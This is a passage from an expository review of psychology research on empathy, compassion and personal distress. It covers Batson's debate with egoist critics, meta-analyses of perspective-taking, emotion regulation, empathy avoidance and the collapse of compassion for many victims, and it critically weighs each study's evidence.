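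A cleaner test is to promise people something that will cheer them up whether or not they help. If they only want to feel better, they can refuse and wait. Cialdini and Mark Schaller claimed some support for the sadness explanation from such an experiment but admitted it was weak. In two experiments by Batson's group, compassionate participants helped just as readily when they expected to be cheered up anyway. Batson and Shaw conclude that relief from sadness is "probably" the wrong explanation. Their caution seems about right, since the evidence came largely from the two sides' own laboratories.

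### Oneness with the victim

Cialdini later accepted that Batson had answered many of these objections, but he raised a different one. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued that people who take someone's perspective or feel close to her come to see part of themselves in her, a feeling they called oneness. If people see the victim as partly themselves, helping her is not selfless. This argument directly challenges the Elaine experiments, because participants may have felt more oneness with an Elaine who shared their interests. On this account, the exit is also useless as a test, because leaving would not separate participants from the part of themselves they see in Elaine.

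In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much they would help from seven levels. The lowest was doing nothing, and the next was giving the person an apartment guide. Higher levels included letting the person stay in their home for several days or a week, and some went beyond that. The students also rated their compassion, distress, sadness and oneness. In this study and two others, compassion no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account.

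This result is striking but has weaknesses. The students only imagined the eviction and gave up nothing. Most people feel obliged to house a sister but not a stranger, and a rating of oneness may simply reflect how close the relationship is. When researchers enter two strongly related feelings into the same analysis, the one they measured more accurately also tends to look like the stronger predictor.

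Batson replied that people who feel compassion do not confuse themselves with the victim, and that caring about someone may even sharpen awareness that she is a separate person. His group ran new experiments in 1997 with a stranger in need and reported that merging of self and other did not explain the link between compassion and helping. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues, in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, answered that a proper test must measure all the plausible selfish motives well and control for them together. Otherwise, as Cialdini and colleagues had complained, an experimenter may rule out guilt in a situation where people help out of sadness, then rule out sadness in another where they help out of guilt.

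This criticism of Batson's method is sound, because he never ran a single experiment that ruled out every selfish motive at once. But to explain all his results, an egoist has to assume that a different selfish motive took over each time Batson ruled one out, and that this happened mainly in compassionate people. That is possible, but the assumptions seem ad hoc.

### Where the dispute stands

In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues published a large online experiment that came closer to the test Cialdini's group had asked for. They had registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Before reading about a woman in need, participants received instructions to take her perspective, instructions to stay objective, or no instructions. They rated their compassion, their self-focused emotions and their overlap with her, and could offer her support.

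Compassion was the strongest emotion in every group. It also predicted the quality of the support participants gave, while self-focused emotions and self-other overlap did not explain it. This result favors Batson's account over Hull's and Cialdini's, and it comes from a far larger experiment than the ones they had argued about.

The experiment also exposed a problem with the older ones. Asking people to take the victim's perspective did not clearly increase their compassion compared with giving no instructions, but asking them to stay objective reduced it. McAuliffe and colleagues later examined this pattern in a meta-analysis. Many of Batson's "high compassion" participants may therefore have been feeling what people ordinarily feel, while his "low compassion" participants were holding back. The comparison between the two groups still holds, but it may show that detachment reduces help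 more than special effort increases it. Giving support in this experiment also took little effort, and because the experiment only measured participants' feelings, something else about compassionate people may have made them write better messages.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson held that Batson's experiments do not rule out some egoistic explanations. May (2011) replied in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* that one of the strongest of these explanations fails once egoism is defined more carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that part of the disagreement comes from using "altruism" in many senses.

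Universal egoism may never be refuted, because its defenders can always suggest another hidden benefit to the helper. The evidence is largely against the narrower claim that compassionate people help only to stop the sight of suffering. This result matters more to a patient. If the nurse stays with the burned boy because she feels at one with him, or because she looks forward to sharing his relief, her motive may be selfish by some definitions, but she could not satisfy it by closing the door.

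### Paying to spare someone pain

Most of the participants in these experiments made one decision, and none lost money by helping. In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (2015), FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues instead had people choose repeatedly between their own gain and a stranger's pain. Participants lay in a brain scanner, started with £20 and made 20 decisions, each about £1. They could keep the whole pound, in which case a person they had met earlier would receive the strongest shock, or give up some or all of it to weaken or prevent the shock. After each decision, they watched a four-second prerecorded video of the result and rated their own distress. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so up to £200 was at stake.

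People were not very generous. The 17 participants whose data were analyzed kept £12.71 on average, and only one chose "no shock" more than once. Those who scored higher on the empathic concern scale gave up more money, with a correlation of .53. The correlation between personal distress scores and money given up was only .16 and not statistically significant.

FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that compassion, rather than distress, motivates costly help, but their sample of 17 people is too small to show this. At that size, a correlation of .53 is compatible with a true value from about .07 to .81, and a correlation of .16 with one from about −.35 to .59. Comparing the two correlations directly gives a *p*-value of about .28, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The personal distress scale is also a poor measure of distress at other people's suffering.

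During the task, however, when a participant reported more distress after one video, she tended to choose a weaker shock on the next trial. The effect was highly significant and did not depend on how compassionate she was in general. Part of it may be an artifact, because a strong shock causes more distress and also leaves more room to choose a weaker one next time, and the reported analysis did not adjust for the previous shock. The rating also didn't distinguish between being upset for the other person and being upset for oneself. Still, the result fits the difficult-escape column of Batson's table. Participants were allowed to quit and keep their hourly pay, but few people would ask to be taken out of a scanner halfway through an experiment. For those who stayed, the obvious way to avoid another upsetting video was to pay for a weaker shock.

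The anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex were more active when participants watched videos of the other person in pain than when they watched videos in which she only moved a finger. In people with high trait compassion, three other areas responded more strongly to the results of generous choices: the caudate, the ventral tegmental area (a small group of midbrain cells that supplies dopamine to reward regions) and the subgenual anterior cingulate, where the activity extended into the ventral striatum. In people with high trait distress, the amygdala and the midbrain were more active when they chose to keep the money.

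FeldmanHall and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between a system for approaching those in need and one for avoiding them, but the contrast is less clear than that. The evidence again consists of differences among 17 people, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the activity they assign to the ventral tegmental area may come from the neighboring periaqueductal gray, which they link to avoidance. Activity in reward regions also doesn't show that participants paid *in order to* feel good, since people who wanted only to see someone spared would also be pleased when it happened.

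## How shared feeling turns into distress or compassion

Psychologists have proposed two processes that could determine whether someone who shares another person's pain wants to help or wants to leave. One is self-other distinction, which a nurse treating a boy's burns uses when she remembers that he is the one who is hurt, even as her own stomach tightens. The other is emotion regulation, which may keep her reaction from overwhelming her. The two overlap in practice, but researchers have mostly studied them with different methods.

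### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997) argued in *Perspective-Taking* that imagining how another person feels has different emotional effects from imagining how you would feel in their place, and that the common advice to encourage kindness by imagining yourself in someone else's shoes confuses the two. They had undergraduates listen to a made-up radio interview with a person in need. Some students tried to imagine how that person felt, some how they themselves would feel in the same situation, and the rest tried to stay objective. Students who imagined the other person's feelings felt mainly compassion, while those who imagined themselves in the situation felt both compassion and distress.

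Imagining oneself in another person's situation therefore seems to add distress without removing compassion. In the figures that McAuliffe and colleagues extracted from this experiment, students who imagined themselves in the situation reported about a third of a standard deviation more compassion than those who imagined the other person's feelings. With 20 students in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

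Lamm, Batson and Decety (2007), in *The Neural Substrate of Human Empathy*, made the same comparison using brain scans. Participants watched videos of patients' faces during a painful medical treatment and imagined either the patient's feelings or being in the patient's place. Buruck, Wendsche and colleagues (2014) report in *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain* that these participants felt more compassion when they focused on the patient and more distress when they focused on themselves. Both tasks activated the insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex. Imagining the patient's feelings produced more activity in parts of the right parietal lobe that researchers link to perspective taking and to the sense of being the one who acts.

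This result is clearer than the one from the radio interview because the two exercises here moved compassion and distress in opposite directions, but it is also less certain. McAuliffe and colleagues' meta-analysis recorded the compassion difference as 0.72 standard deviations, based on two groups of eight people. A 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about −0.2 to 1.7, so the study alone can't show that focusing on the patient increases compassion.

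The most likely reason for the added distress is that a person who imagines being burned faces a threat of her own, though only an imagined one. She can end it by thinking about something else, which does not help the boy. But she can imagine her own hand in the fire without being confused about who is in pain, so these experiments show the effect of thinking about oneself rather than of mistaking another person's feeling for one's own.

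### Correcting for one's own state

Other researchers have tried to measure that confusion directly. *How Much of Me Do I See in Other Minds?* gives the example of a hiker who is thrilled to cross a rope bridge while her companion is terrified of heights. To respond well, she has to set her own excitement aside. Otherwise, she will underestimate her companion's fear, an error called emotional egocentricity bias.

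Giorgia Silani's team devised a task to produce this bias in the laboratory. A participant sees two pictures, one labeled as hers and one as her colleague's. If her picture shows a slug, an experimenter strokes her hand with something slimy. The colleague's picture might show a pom-pom, meaning the colleague is supposedly feeling something soft. The participant then rates how pleasant the colleague's experience is. People tend to give lower ratings when they have just felt something slimy than when they have felt something pleasant.

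In *Right Supramarginal Gyrus Is Crucial to Overcome Emotional Egocentricity Bias*, Silani, Lamm and colleagues (2013) reported two scanning experiments with this task. The right supramarginal gyrus, an area toward the back of the brain above the ear, was more active when participants had to judge a feeling that conflicted with their own. When the researchers temporarily disrupted the area with magnetic pulses through the skull, the bias grew substantially. This is stronger evidence than a scan alone that the area helps correct the bias, because changing its activity changed people's judgments. Shortening the touch and the pictures also increased the bias, which suggests that the correction takes time.

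A later experiment by an overlapping team did not confirm this result. In *When differences matter*, Bukowski, Tik and colleagues tested 31 women twice, a week apart, using a different pattern of magnetic pulses from the earlier experiment. They stimulated the right supramarginal gyrus in one session and the top of the head, as a control, in the other. They doubled the number of trials and compared each woman with herself, whereas Silani's group had compared separate groups of people. They expected stimulating the gyrus to increase the bias again, but the bias averaged 0.02 points on a four-point intensity scale after that stimulation and 0.07 points after the control. This difference was in the opposite direction from the one they expected and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .069).

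Bukowski and colleagues then looked for an explanation in participants' scores on a questionnaire about understanding other people's feelings. Stimulation tended to reduce the bias in women with low scores and increase it in women with high scores (*r* = .51). This difference may be real, since the same pulses can affect different brains differently. But the team had not predicted it and looked for it only after the main result failed, so it needs to be tested in a new sample. The scans confirmed that the area is more active when the participant's feeling conflicts with the colleague's, but the change in a woman's activity there did not reliably predict the change in her bias. The area also responds when people in a neutral mood watch someone in pain, even though they have little feeling of their own to correct for.

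The bias also varies with age. Riva, Triscoli and colleagues (2016) note in *Emotional Egocentricity Bias Across the Life-Span* that it is larger in children than in young adults. In *The role of right supra-marginal gyrus and secondary somatosensory cortex*, Riva, Lenger and colleagues (2022) found more bias in older adults than in younger adults and adolescents. The connection between the supramarginal gyrus and areas that process touch partly accounted for this difference, and the researchers concluded that the connection matters more than the gyrus's own activity.

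Even if the supramarginal gyrus corrects for one's own state, that would not explain empathic distress, because the egocentric bias runs in the opposite direction. A participant who has touched a slug projects her own disgust onto her colleague, whereas in distress as Singer describes it, the other person's suffering becomes one's own burden. The closest laboratory equivalent is the altercentric bias, in which a colleague's supposed feeling affects how a participant rates her own. Bukowski and colleagues measured both biases and found them about equally small, but they did not ask how distressed or compassionate anyone felt. The situation was also mild, since hardly anyone would be distressed enough by a colleague touching a slug to need to leave the room.

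Singer's account links a blurred boundary between self and other to distress and withdrawal. This also seems to conflict with the argument by Neuberg and colleagues, in the dispute over oneness, that overlap between self and other leads people to make sacrifices to help others. Both can be right if they mean different things by overlap. For example, a mother may feel that her son is part of her and still know that the broken arm is his.

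The evidence that self-other distinction matters for distress is mostly indirect. Whether people who see suffering think about themselves or the sufferer seems to affect how distressed they become. It is less clear whether mistaking another's feeling for one's own has any effect.

### What people feel without instructions

Batson and others used the instruction to imagine another person's feelings mainly to induce compassion in experiments on helping. Those experiments usually compared it with an instruction to stay objective. That comparison can't show whether imagining raises compassion or staying objective lowers it. To find out, McAuliffe and colleagues looked for experiments that also included people who received no instructions. They collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers, including unpublished ones. The differences below are in standard deviations of self-reported compassion, and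 a positive number means that the instruction named first produced more compassion.

| Instructions compared | Comparisons | Average difference (95% interval) | Range across nine methods of estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the other vs. none | 18 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17) | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| None vs. stay objective | 13 | 0.45 (0.35 to 0.55) | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Imagine the other vs. stay objective | 107 | 0.68 (0.61 to 0.76) | 0.05 to 0.68 |
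| Imagine oneself vs. stay objective | 17 | 0.56 (0.37 to 0.75) | 0.34 to 0.65 |
| Imagine the other vs. imagine oneself | 19 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | −0.03 to 0.12 |

Staying objective lowered compassion by almost half a standard deviation, while imagining the other person's feelings hardly raised it. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, so McAuliffe and colleagues recalculated each average effect with eight other methods, most of them designed to correct for missing studies.

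The problem is most serious for the 107 comparisons between imagining the other and staying objective, many of which had about 20 people in each group. Ninety were statistically significant, although only 43 had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. One of the harshest corrections reduces the average to 0.05. McAuliffe and colleagues think the true effect is medium-sized, because the other comparisons imply a medium effect. Adding the first two rows of the table gives 0.08 + 0.45 = 0.53, below the uncorrected 0.68 but far from zero.

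People who pay attention to someone in need usually seem to feel compassion already, which supports the suspicion that Batson's "low compassion" participants were holding theirs back. If so, caring about suffering after noticing it needs less explanation than noticing it and not caring.

Compassion that arises without instructions may be an automatic response to seeing suffering, or it may come from a routine effort to take the sufferer's perspective. McAuliffe and colleagues point out that both could be true, and they cite evidence that a distracting mental task weakens parts of the empathic response, which favors the effort explanation. If compassion takes effort, a nurse at the end of a double shift may lose it even though she has not decided to be detached.

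The conclusion has limits. Most participants were Western students who had to attend to one sympathetically presented victim. In some experiments, imagining the other's feelings did raise compassion among people who are usually less agreeable or less concerned about others. Participants told to remain detached may also understate their compassion when they rate it. McAuliffe and colleagues did not analyze distress, so the claim that imagining oneself in the situation adds distress still rests on a few small studies.

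### Eisenberg's account of arousal

Nancy Eisenberg and Richard Fabes argued that whether an onlooker feels compassion or distress depends mainly on how she regulates her emotions. In their account, another person's suffering arouses her emotionally. If the arousal stays tolerable, her attention remains on the sufferer and she feels compassion. If it becomes too strong, it is unpleasant in itself, so her attention turns to her own state and she becomes distressed. Eisenberg calls this empathic over-arousal.

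How aroused someone gets depends on how intensely she reacts and how well she can manage the reaction, for example by shifting her attention or calming herself. People who feel strongly should therefore be the most compassionate if they regulate their feelings well, and the most easily distressed if they regulate them badly.

Eisenberg, Fabes and their colleagues tested this account on young schoolchildren in a 1996 study. Among children with moderate or good regulation, those with more intense emotions were more compassionate, as the account predicts. Poorly regulated children were low in compassion however intense their emotions were. This result fits the account less well, because a poorly regulated child with mild emotions should rarely become over-aroused and so should still feel some compassion. Regulation may also help children feel compassion in another way, such as by letting them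 keep their attention on another person.

The physiological evidence is also mixed. In a 1989 experiment, Eisenberg's group showed adults and children a film about people in need and then gave them a chance to help. Adults whose hearts slowed during the film tended to be more willing to help, and children whose faces showed distress tended to help less. The 1996 study measured vagal tone, which is how much the heart rate varies with breathing and which many researchers take as a sign of the ability to calm oneself. Boys with higher vagal tone described themselves as more compassionate, but the pattern was reversed in girls, and the account does not explain this difference.

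Stress provides another test, since it arouses people before they see anyone suffer. Buruck and colleagues randomly assigned participants to give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unfamiliar evaluators, or to do easier versions of these tasks alone. Both groups then rated how much pain people in pictures were feeling. Among the 104 participants in the analysis, those under stress gave lower ratings. This roughly fits the idea that arousal turns attention inward. Egocentricity bias would, if anything, predict higher ratings, because people in an unpleasant state should see more unpleasantness in others. Buruck and colleagues conclude that people under stress need to reduce their empathic distress to remain helpful, but they measured only pain ratings, which don't show how distressed participants were or how willing they were to help.

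Eisenberg's account also implies that compassion should fall once distress becomes strong, but in the photograph experiment by Fabi and colleagues, the two rose together. Photographs of strangers may never arouse students enough for compassion to fall, in which case the experiment doesn't count against her account. But the account doesn't specify in advance how much arousal is too much, so a researcher who finds no drop can always say the scenes were too mild. An independently measurable threshold would make the account easier to test.

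### Reappraisal and compassion as ways of coping

An onlooker can try to regulate strong feelings before they turn into distress. She can distract herself, suppress the outward signs of what she feels, or accept the feeling and tolerate it without fighting it. She can also use reappraisal, the strategy psychologists have studied most, to change what the situation means to her. For example, a nurse changing a boy's dressings might remind herself that clean dressings prevent infection and that he will recover.

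Lamm, Batson and Decety showed participants patients whose faces all expressed pain, and told them that the treatment had worked for some patients and failed for others. This information changed how participants reacted, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and nearby regions changed too.

Engen and Singer (2015) compared reappraisal with compassion in 15 people who had practiced compassion meditation for years. In a scanner, each meditator saw film clips of people in distress and at different times used reappraisal, generated compassion, or simply watched. Both techniques made them feel better than simply watching did, reappraisal mainly by lowering negative feeling and compassion mainly by raising positive feeling.

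This difference makes compassion an unusual form of emotion regulation. The nurse who uses it still finds the screaming painful, but she also feels warmth toward the boy, which may make it bearable to stay. Klimecki and Singer saw a similar pattern in beginners, whose positive feelings increased after compassion training while their negative feelings stayed the same. The result from the meditators is limited because they were experts in one of the two techniques but not necessarily in the other, and because nobody measured whether they helped anyone.

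Reappraisal may also have a drawback when someone else is suffering, depending largely on which new meaning the onlooker chooses. An onlooker who thinks "the treatment is working" still acknowledges the boy's pain, but one who thinks "this is not really happening" no longer has a reason to help him. Weng, Lapate and colleagues (2018) note in *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training* that part of the effect of reappraisal comes from looking less at the upsetting parts of a picture.

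Weng and colleagues tracked people's eyes to see whether compassion has the opposite effect. They randomly assigned healthy adults with no meditation experience to either compassion or reappraisal training for 30 minutes a day over two weeks. Before and after the training, participants looked at pictures in a scanner for 12 seconds each. Some pictures showed suffering, such as a burn victim or a crying child, and others showed people working or walking down a street. The compassion group silently wished the people well, while the reappraisal group reinterpreted the pictures, for instance by telling themselves that a scene came from a movie and nobody was really hurt.

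Only 24 of the 56 people who completed the experiment had usable eye-tracking data, 12 in each group. The researchers calculated how much of the time each person looked at the emotionally important parts of a picture, such as faces and wounds.

| Share of time on the important parts | Pictures of suffering | Neutral pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion group | 54.2% | 50.7% |
| Reappraisal group | 53.3% | 55.0% |

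The compassion group looked more at the important parts of pictures when they showed suffering than when they were neutral, and the reappraisal group did not. This difference between the groups comes largely from the neutral pictures. In the pictures of suffering, both groups spent almost the same share of time on the important parts, so there is no sign that reappraisal made people look away. The difference did not grow with training. Participants had already learned the basics of their technique before the first scan, so the compassion group's small preference seems to come from using compassion at that moment rather than from two weeks of practice.

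Among people who had trained in compassion, those whose preference for looking at suffering increased most tended to show a drop in activity in the amygdala, a region that responds to threats and other things that matter to a person. The reappraisal group showed no such link. A region spanning the right anterior insula and the orbitofrontal cortex showed a similar pattern in the compassion group and the opposite pattern in the reappraisal group. Weng and colleagues suggest that compassion training may help people look at suffering while reacting less to it.

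That would fit Eisenberg's account well, but the evidence is weak. The link with the amygdala in the compassion group was borderline significant (*p* = .05) and depends on 12 people. Participants did not rate their distress, so the researchers inferred it from activity in brain regions that also respond to many other things. They also cite an earlier study in which amygdala activity increased after compassion training, when participants viewed negative pictures without trying to feel compassion. Training might reduce the amygdala's response by making people calmer, or increase it by making suffering matter more to them, so almost any result could count in favor of the training.

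### A different state, or a stronger dose?

Eisenberg treats compassion and distress as different emotions and uses arousal to explain which one occurs. Her account can suggest a stronger view, that the two are the same shared pain at different strengths and a compassionate person simply shares a tolerable amount. This view is worth considering because it would simplify the training of nurses, which would only need to reduce how much pain they share.

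| | If they differ only in intensity | If they are different states |
|---|---|---|
| Calming a distressed onlooker | Turns her distress into compassion | Reduces her distress, but need not make her compassionate |
| Increasing compassion in a distressed onlooker | Requires her to share less of the pain | Can happen while she shares just as much |
| Two equally aroused onlookers, one thinking of herself and one of the sufferer | Respond alike | Respond differently |

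The findings on reappraisal and compassion count against the intensity view, which treats compassion as a weaker form of distress. On that view, lowering negative feeling should produce compassion, but the meditators in Engen and Singer's study generated it mainly by increasing positive feeling. The radio interview experiment also counts against the view, because imagining oneself in trouble increased distress but left compassion about the same.

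Experienced meditators also don't seem to become compassionate by reacting less. In *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008) played emotional sounds, including sounds of distress, to experts and novices who were meditating on compassion. The listeners' pupils widened, a sign of arousal, and Klimecki and Singer report that the experts showed more activity than the novices in the middle insula, a region involved in sensing the state of one's own body. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compassion is a weaker form of distress, although experts may differ from novices in many ways besides their training.

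The best evidence for the intensity view is Batson's finding that compassionate participants began to act like distressed ones when the shocks were severe. But the severe shocks had apparently made them afraid for themselves, which is different from feeling more empathy.

Most plausibly, distress and compassion are different states, and intensity is one of the things that can shift a person from one to the other. None of these studies tests this directly, because none held arousal constant while changing what people were thinking about. A better experiment would show everyone the same suffering at two levels of severity, ask half of them to think about themselves and half about the sufferer, measure their arousal throughout, and then offer them an easy way to leave. If equally aroused people leave when thinking about themselves but stay to help when thinking about the sufferer, intensity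 can't be the whole difference. If only arousal predicts who leaves, then the simpler view that the two differ only in intensity is right, and calming the nurse down would be enough.

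## Avoiding empathy, and why concern falls as victims multiply

Most experiments on self-other distinction and emotion regulation start with someone who is already looking at a person in pain. Outside the laboratory, people often choose whether to look. A nurse can apply to a children's burn unit or to an outpatient clinic, and she makes that choice before she feels anything for a particular child.

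### Motives for avoiding and seeking empathy

In *Empathy: A Motivated Account*, the Stanford psychologist Jamil Zaki (2014) set out to explain why empathy looks automatic in some situations and disappears in others. Adam Smith observed that people who watch a tightrope walker wobble twist their own bodies without meaning to. But people often share less of the pain of someone from a rival group, and physicians who see a needle pierce someone's skin show a weakened brain response within about 110 milliseconds. Zaki argues that people's goals for what they feel can change empathy both before and after it begins. He uses "empathy" to include understanding other minds as well as sharing feelings.

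| Motives to avoid empathy | Motives to seek empathy |
|---|---|
| Sharing someone's pain hurts | Sharing someone's joy is pleasant |
| Empathy may lead to giving up money or time | Empathy strengthens relationships |
| Empathy gets in the way of competing | Other people approve of it |

An onlooker can act on these motives by choosing which situations to enter, shifting her attention, or reappraising the victim. Zaki describes an experiment in which Pancer put an unattended table with a donation appeal in a busy university walkway. Passersby kept farther away when the appeal showed a suffering child than when it showed a healthy one. Davis and his colleagues found that people with high personal distress scores were less willing to volunteer for work with disfigured patients or victims of sexual assault. Both results fit the idea that people avoid suffering because they expect it to upset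 them.

Reappraisal can change how people feel about a victim they can't avoid seeing. An onlooker who does not want to feel for a homeless man can decide that the man is exaggerating or brought his troubles on himself. Other reappraisals are kinder. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoianova and Marsh (2017) asked people to look at images of others in distress and either think hopefully about them or distance themselves, then decide how much of a sum of money to donate. Both techniques reduced negative feelings, but only hopeful thinking also increased positive ones. In a community sample, hopeful thinking led to larger donations than distancing did.

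People can also withdraw emotionally while staying with someone who is suffering. For *From disconnection to compassion*, Troncoso, Zepeda and colleagues (2025) had 42 people sit with an actor playing a man with dementia, who spoke for about 90 seconds about his fear of forgetting his wife. In interviews afterward, participants said they had first felt his anguish in their own bodies. Some then detached themselves and felt it fade, while others stayed distressed. A third group wanted to relieve his suffering but felt intense bodily discomfort and little warmth, and a fourth felt warm and steady and wanted to support him. The third group fits poorly into a simple division between distress and compassion, because its members combined the discomfort of distress with the wish to help that marks compassion.

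Zaki's account may explain too much. He allows the goals to be unconscious, so a defender can attribute almost any loss of empathy to a hidden motive. A surgeon might respond weakly to needles to protect herself, or because she has seen thousands of them. The account is easier to test when people can openly choose between empathy and something else.

### A choice between feeling and describing

In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) gave people that choice using an empathy selection task. Participants choose between two decks of cards, usually 40 times in a row, and see a photograph of a person after each choice. In the basic version, the instructions for one deck are to feel what the person feels and write a sentence about it, and for the other to stay detached and write a sentence about the person's age and gender. Participants aren't asked to help, and they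 have to spend at least ten seconds on either task, so they can't save time by choosing the easier one.

Across 11 online studies with 1,204 people, participants chose the empathy deck 36% of the time on average, with individual studies ranging from 22% to 41%. They rated it 0.56 standard deviations more effortful than the other deck and felt 0.54 standard deviations less successful at it. People who found empathy more effortful chose it less often (*r* = −.23), but feeling successful at it was a better predictor of choosing it (*r* = .39). The odds of choosing empathy also fell by about 2% with each trial, or roughly half over 40 trials.

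Fear of distress can't fully explain these choices, because participants were about as reluctant to share joy as to share anger or sadness. In three of the studies, which included photographs of people who looked happy, participants chose to share the feelings of happy people 34%, 34% and 38% of the time, compared with 41%, 35% and 37% for angry or sad people.

Writing down a stranger's age and gender is easier than guessing his feelings, which could explain why participants avoided the empathy deck. Cameron and colleagues therefore ran a version in which both decks required three words about the person's emotion, and only one also required sharing it. Participants still chose empathy only 41% of the time. In another version, both decks required empathy, for either three seconds or ten, and participants chose the longer time in 38% of trials. The longer time made them only slightly more upset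 (6.05 against 5.88 on a nine-point scale), and those who were more upset overall did not choose it less often.

Two further studies changed how good people thought they were at empathy. After participants had practiced, the experimenters told one group that they were better than 95% of others at empathizing and another group that they were only average. In the two studies, the people told they were better chose empathy 48% and 51% of the time, compared with 22% and 33% for those told they were average. Cameron and colleagues conclude that people avoid empathy because it is mentally demanding. But the people praised for empathy were also told that they were only average at describing, the task on the other deck, and vice versa. The result may only show that people prefer tasks they think they are good at.

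Whether people choose to empathize also seems to depend on how hard the other task is. In *To empathize with a group or an individual*, Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025) had 296 Americans choose between empathizing with and describing the people in photographs, which showed either one person or a group. They preregistered their analysis. Participants chose empathy in 34% of trials for single people but 53% for groups. They found empathizing about equally effortful for both, but found groups harder to describe. The photographs differed in other ways too, since the groups showed whole bodies and more varied expressions, while the single people had neutral faces.

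People don't always avoid empathy. In a supplementary study by Cameron and colleagues, participants who read short descriptions of good and bad events preferred the empathy deck and felt more successful at empathizing. A photograph alone gives participants little information about a person, far less than a nurse has after weeks with a patient. Individuals also differ widely in how often they choose empathy, and Ferguson and Inzlicht (2022), in *Reliability of the empathy selection task*, note that little research has examined which traits predict these choices.

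### Do people avoid compassion too?

*Caring is Costly* (Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2021) added a deck that asked for compassion, to test whether people would choose to feel it. Participants avoided the deck, although advocates describe compassion as warm and rewarding. They also rated compassion as more mentally taxing than either empathy or detachment, and those who found it more taxing chose it less often.

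Participants were less likely to avoid compassion for people close to them than for strangers, and feeling it for people close to them was less taxing. In the final study, which used more detailed and immersive pleas for help, they preferred to escape from compassion but were just as keen to escape from staying detached, so that study gives no evidence that they disliked compassion in particular.

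These results count against the idea that people turn away from suffering only because it distresses them, but they don't show that compassion itself makes people withdraw. Participants in the task have to produce a feeling on demand for a series of strangers, which may be tiring even if the feeling itself is pleasant. McAuliffe and colleagues found that trying to imagine a victim's feelings hardly raises compassion, so the participants' effort may also have added little to the compassion they already felt.

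A second reason to avoid compassion is that it leads to helping. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, describe an experiment by Shaw, Batson and Todd in which people expected either a large or a small request for help. Those who expected a large one chose to hear a less moving version of the appeal, apparently because they knew a moving one would be hard to refuse. In Batson's own experiments with easy escape, compassionate participants stayed to help, but they had already met the victim before they could leave. Someone who expects to feel compassion, and expects helping to be burdensome, can leave before meeting the victim.

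### From one victim to many

People may have another reason to protect themselves from compassion when there are many victims. Researchers use "collapse of compassion," or "compassion fade," for two patterns that are easy to confuse. In one, people feel or give less in total for many victims than for one. In the other, the total stays the same or grows more slowly than the number of victims, so each victim receives less. These invented donations show the difference.

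| | Gift for one child | Gift for eight children | Gift per child in the group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every child counts equally | $5 | $40 | $5 |
| The total grows too slowly | $5 | $8 | $1 |
| The total falls | $5 | $4 | $0.50 |

The identifiable victim effect is a related but distinct tendency to help one identified person more readily than victims who appear only as statistics. A named child differs from "thousands of starving people" in both identity and number, and Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, propose that these work through different mental processes. To isolate the effect of number, an experimenter has to compare one identified victim with several identified victims.

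In a study summarized by Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) in *Compassion Fade*, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to a life-saving treatment for either one sick child or eight. The total sum needed was the same either way, and all the contributions went to children with cancer. People tended to report more compassion for the single child, but also more distress. The drop in feeling from one victim to eight may therefore be partly a drop in distress.

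The psychologist Paul Slovic explains the fall in concern by the limits of attention and feeling. People see one person with a face and a name as a coherent whole, so they think about her more and form a stronger impression of her. A group seems vaguer, and the quick, intuitive feelings that guide much of moral judgment respond weakly to numbers. Cameron and Payne compare this limit to hearing, which picks up some frequencies and misses others. On this view, a large group arouses little compassion to begin with, so people don't have to suppress it.

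Cameron and Payne proposed instead that people expect compassion for many victims to be overwhelming or expensive, so they stop themselves from feeling it. They counted 22 studies that had found a collapse in compassion, and in 15 of them the experimenters had asked for a donation. If people are protecting themselves, the collapse should depend on whether they have a reason to suppress their compassion and how well they can do it. Neither should matter much if feelings for groups are simply weak.

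### Cameron and Payne's experiments

Cameron and Payne first tested whether people think a larger group would cost more to help. In a preliminary study, 61 students saw pictures of either one child or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan then at war. Students who saw eight children rated the cost of helping at 4.47 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.31 among those who saw one.

In the first experiment, 120 students saw the same pictures, with the children's names and ages. Half learned beforehand that they would have to state how much they would donate, and the others expected only to rate their feelings. Students who expected no request reported more compassion for eight children than for one (*p* = .05). Students who expected a request reported slightly less for eight than for one, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = .28). The effect of the number of children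 differed between the two conditions (*p* = .03), mainly because expecting a request lowered compassion for the eight. The experiment is often cited as evidence about what causes the collapse of compassion, although compassion did not clearly fall in either condition when there were more children.

In the second experiment, 60 students expected a donation request and saw one, four or eight children. For a minute they moved a slider to show how upset they felt for the children, then filled in a questionnaire about their difficulties in managing emotions. Skilled regulators were less upset when they saw more children (*p* = .001), whereas the number made no clear difference to poor regulators (*p* = .24). The skilled students' feelings for the larger groups stayed low from the start rather than rising and then falling, so Cameron and Payne infer that these students prevented the feelings instead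 of dampening them. However, skill was not randomly assigned, and skilled regulators may differ from others in many ways.

In the third experiment, researchers dealt with that problem by telling half of the 112 students to be detached and feel nothing, and the others to let themselves feel whatever came. In the detached group, feelings for one child grew over the minute, but feelings for eight did not. In the other group, both grew in parallel.

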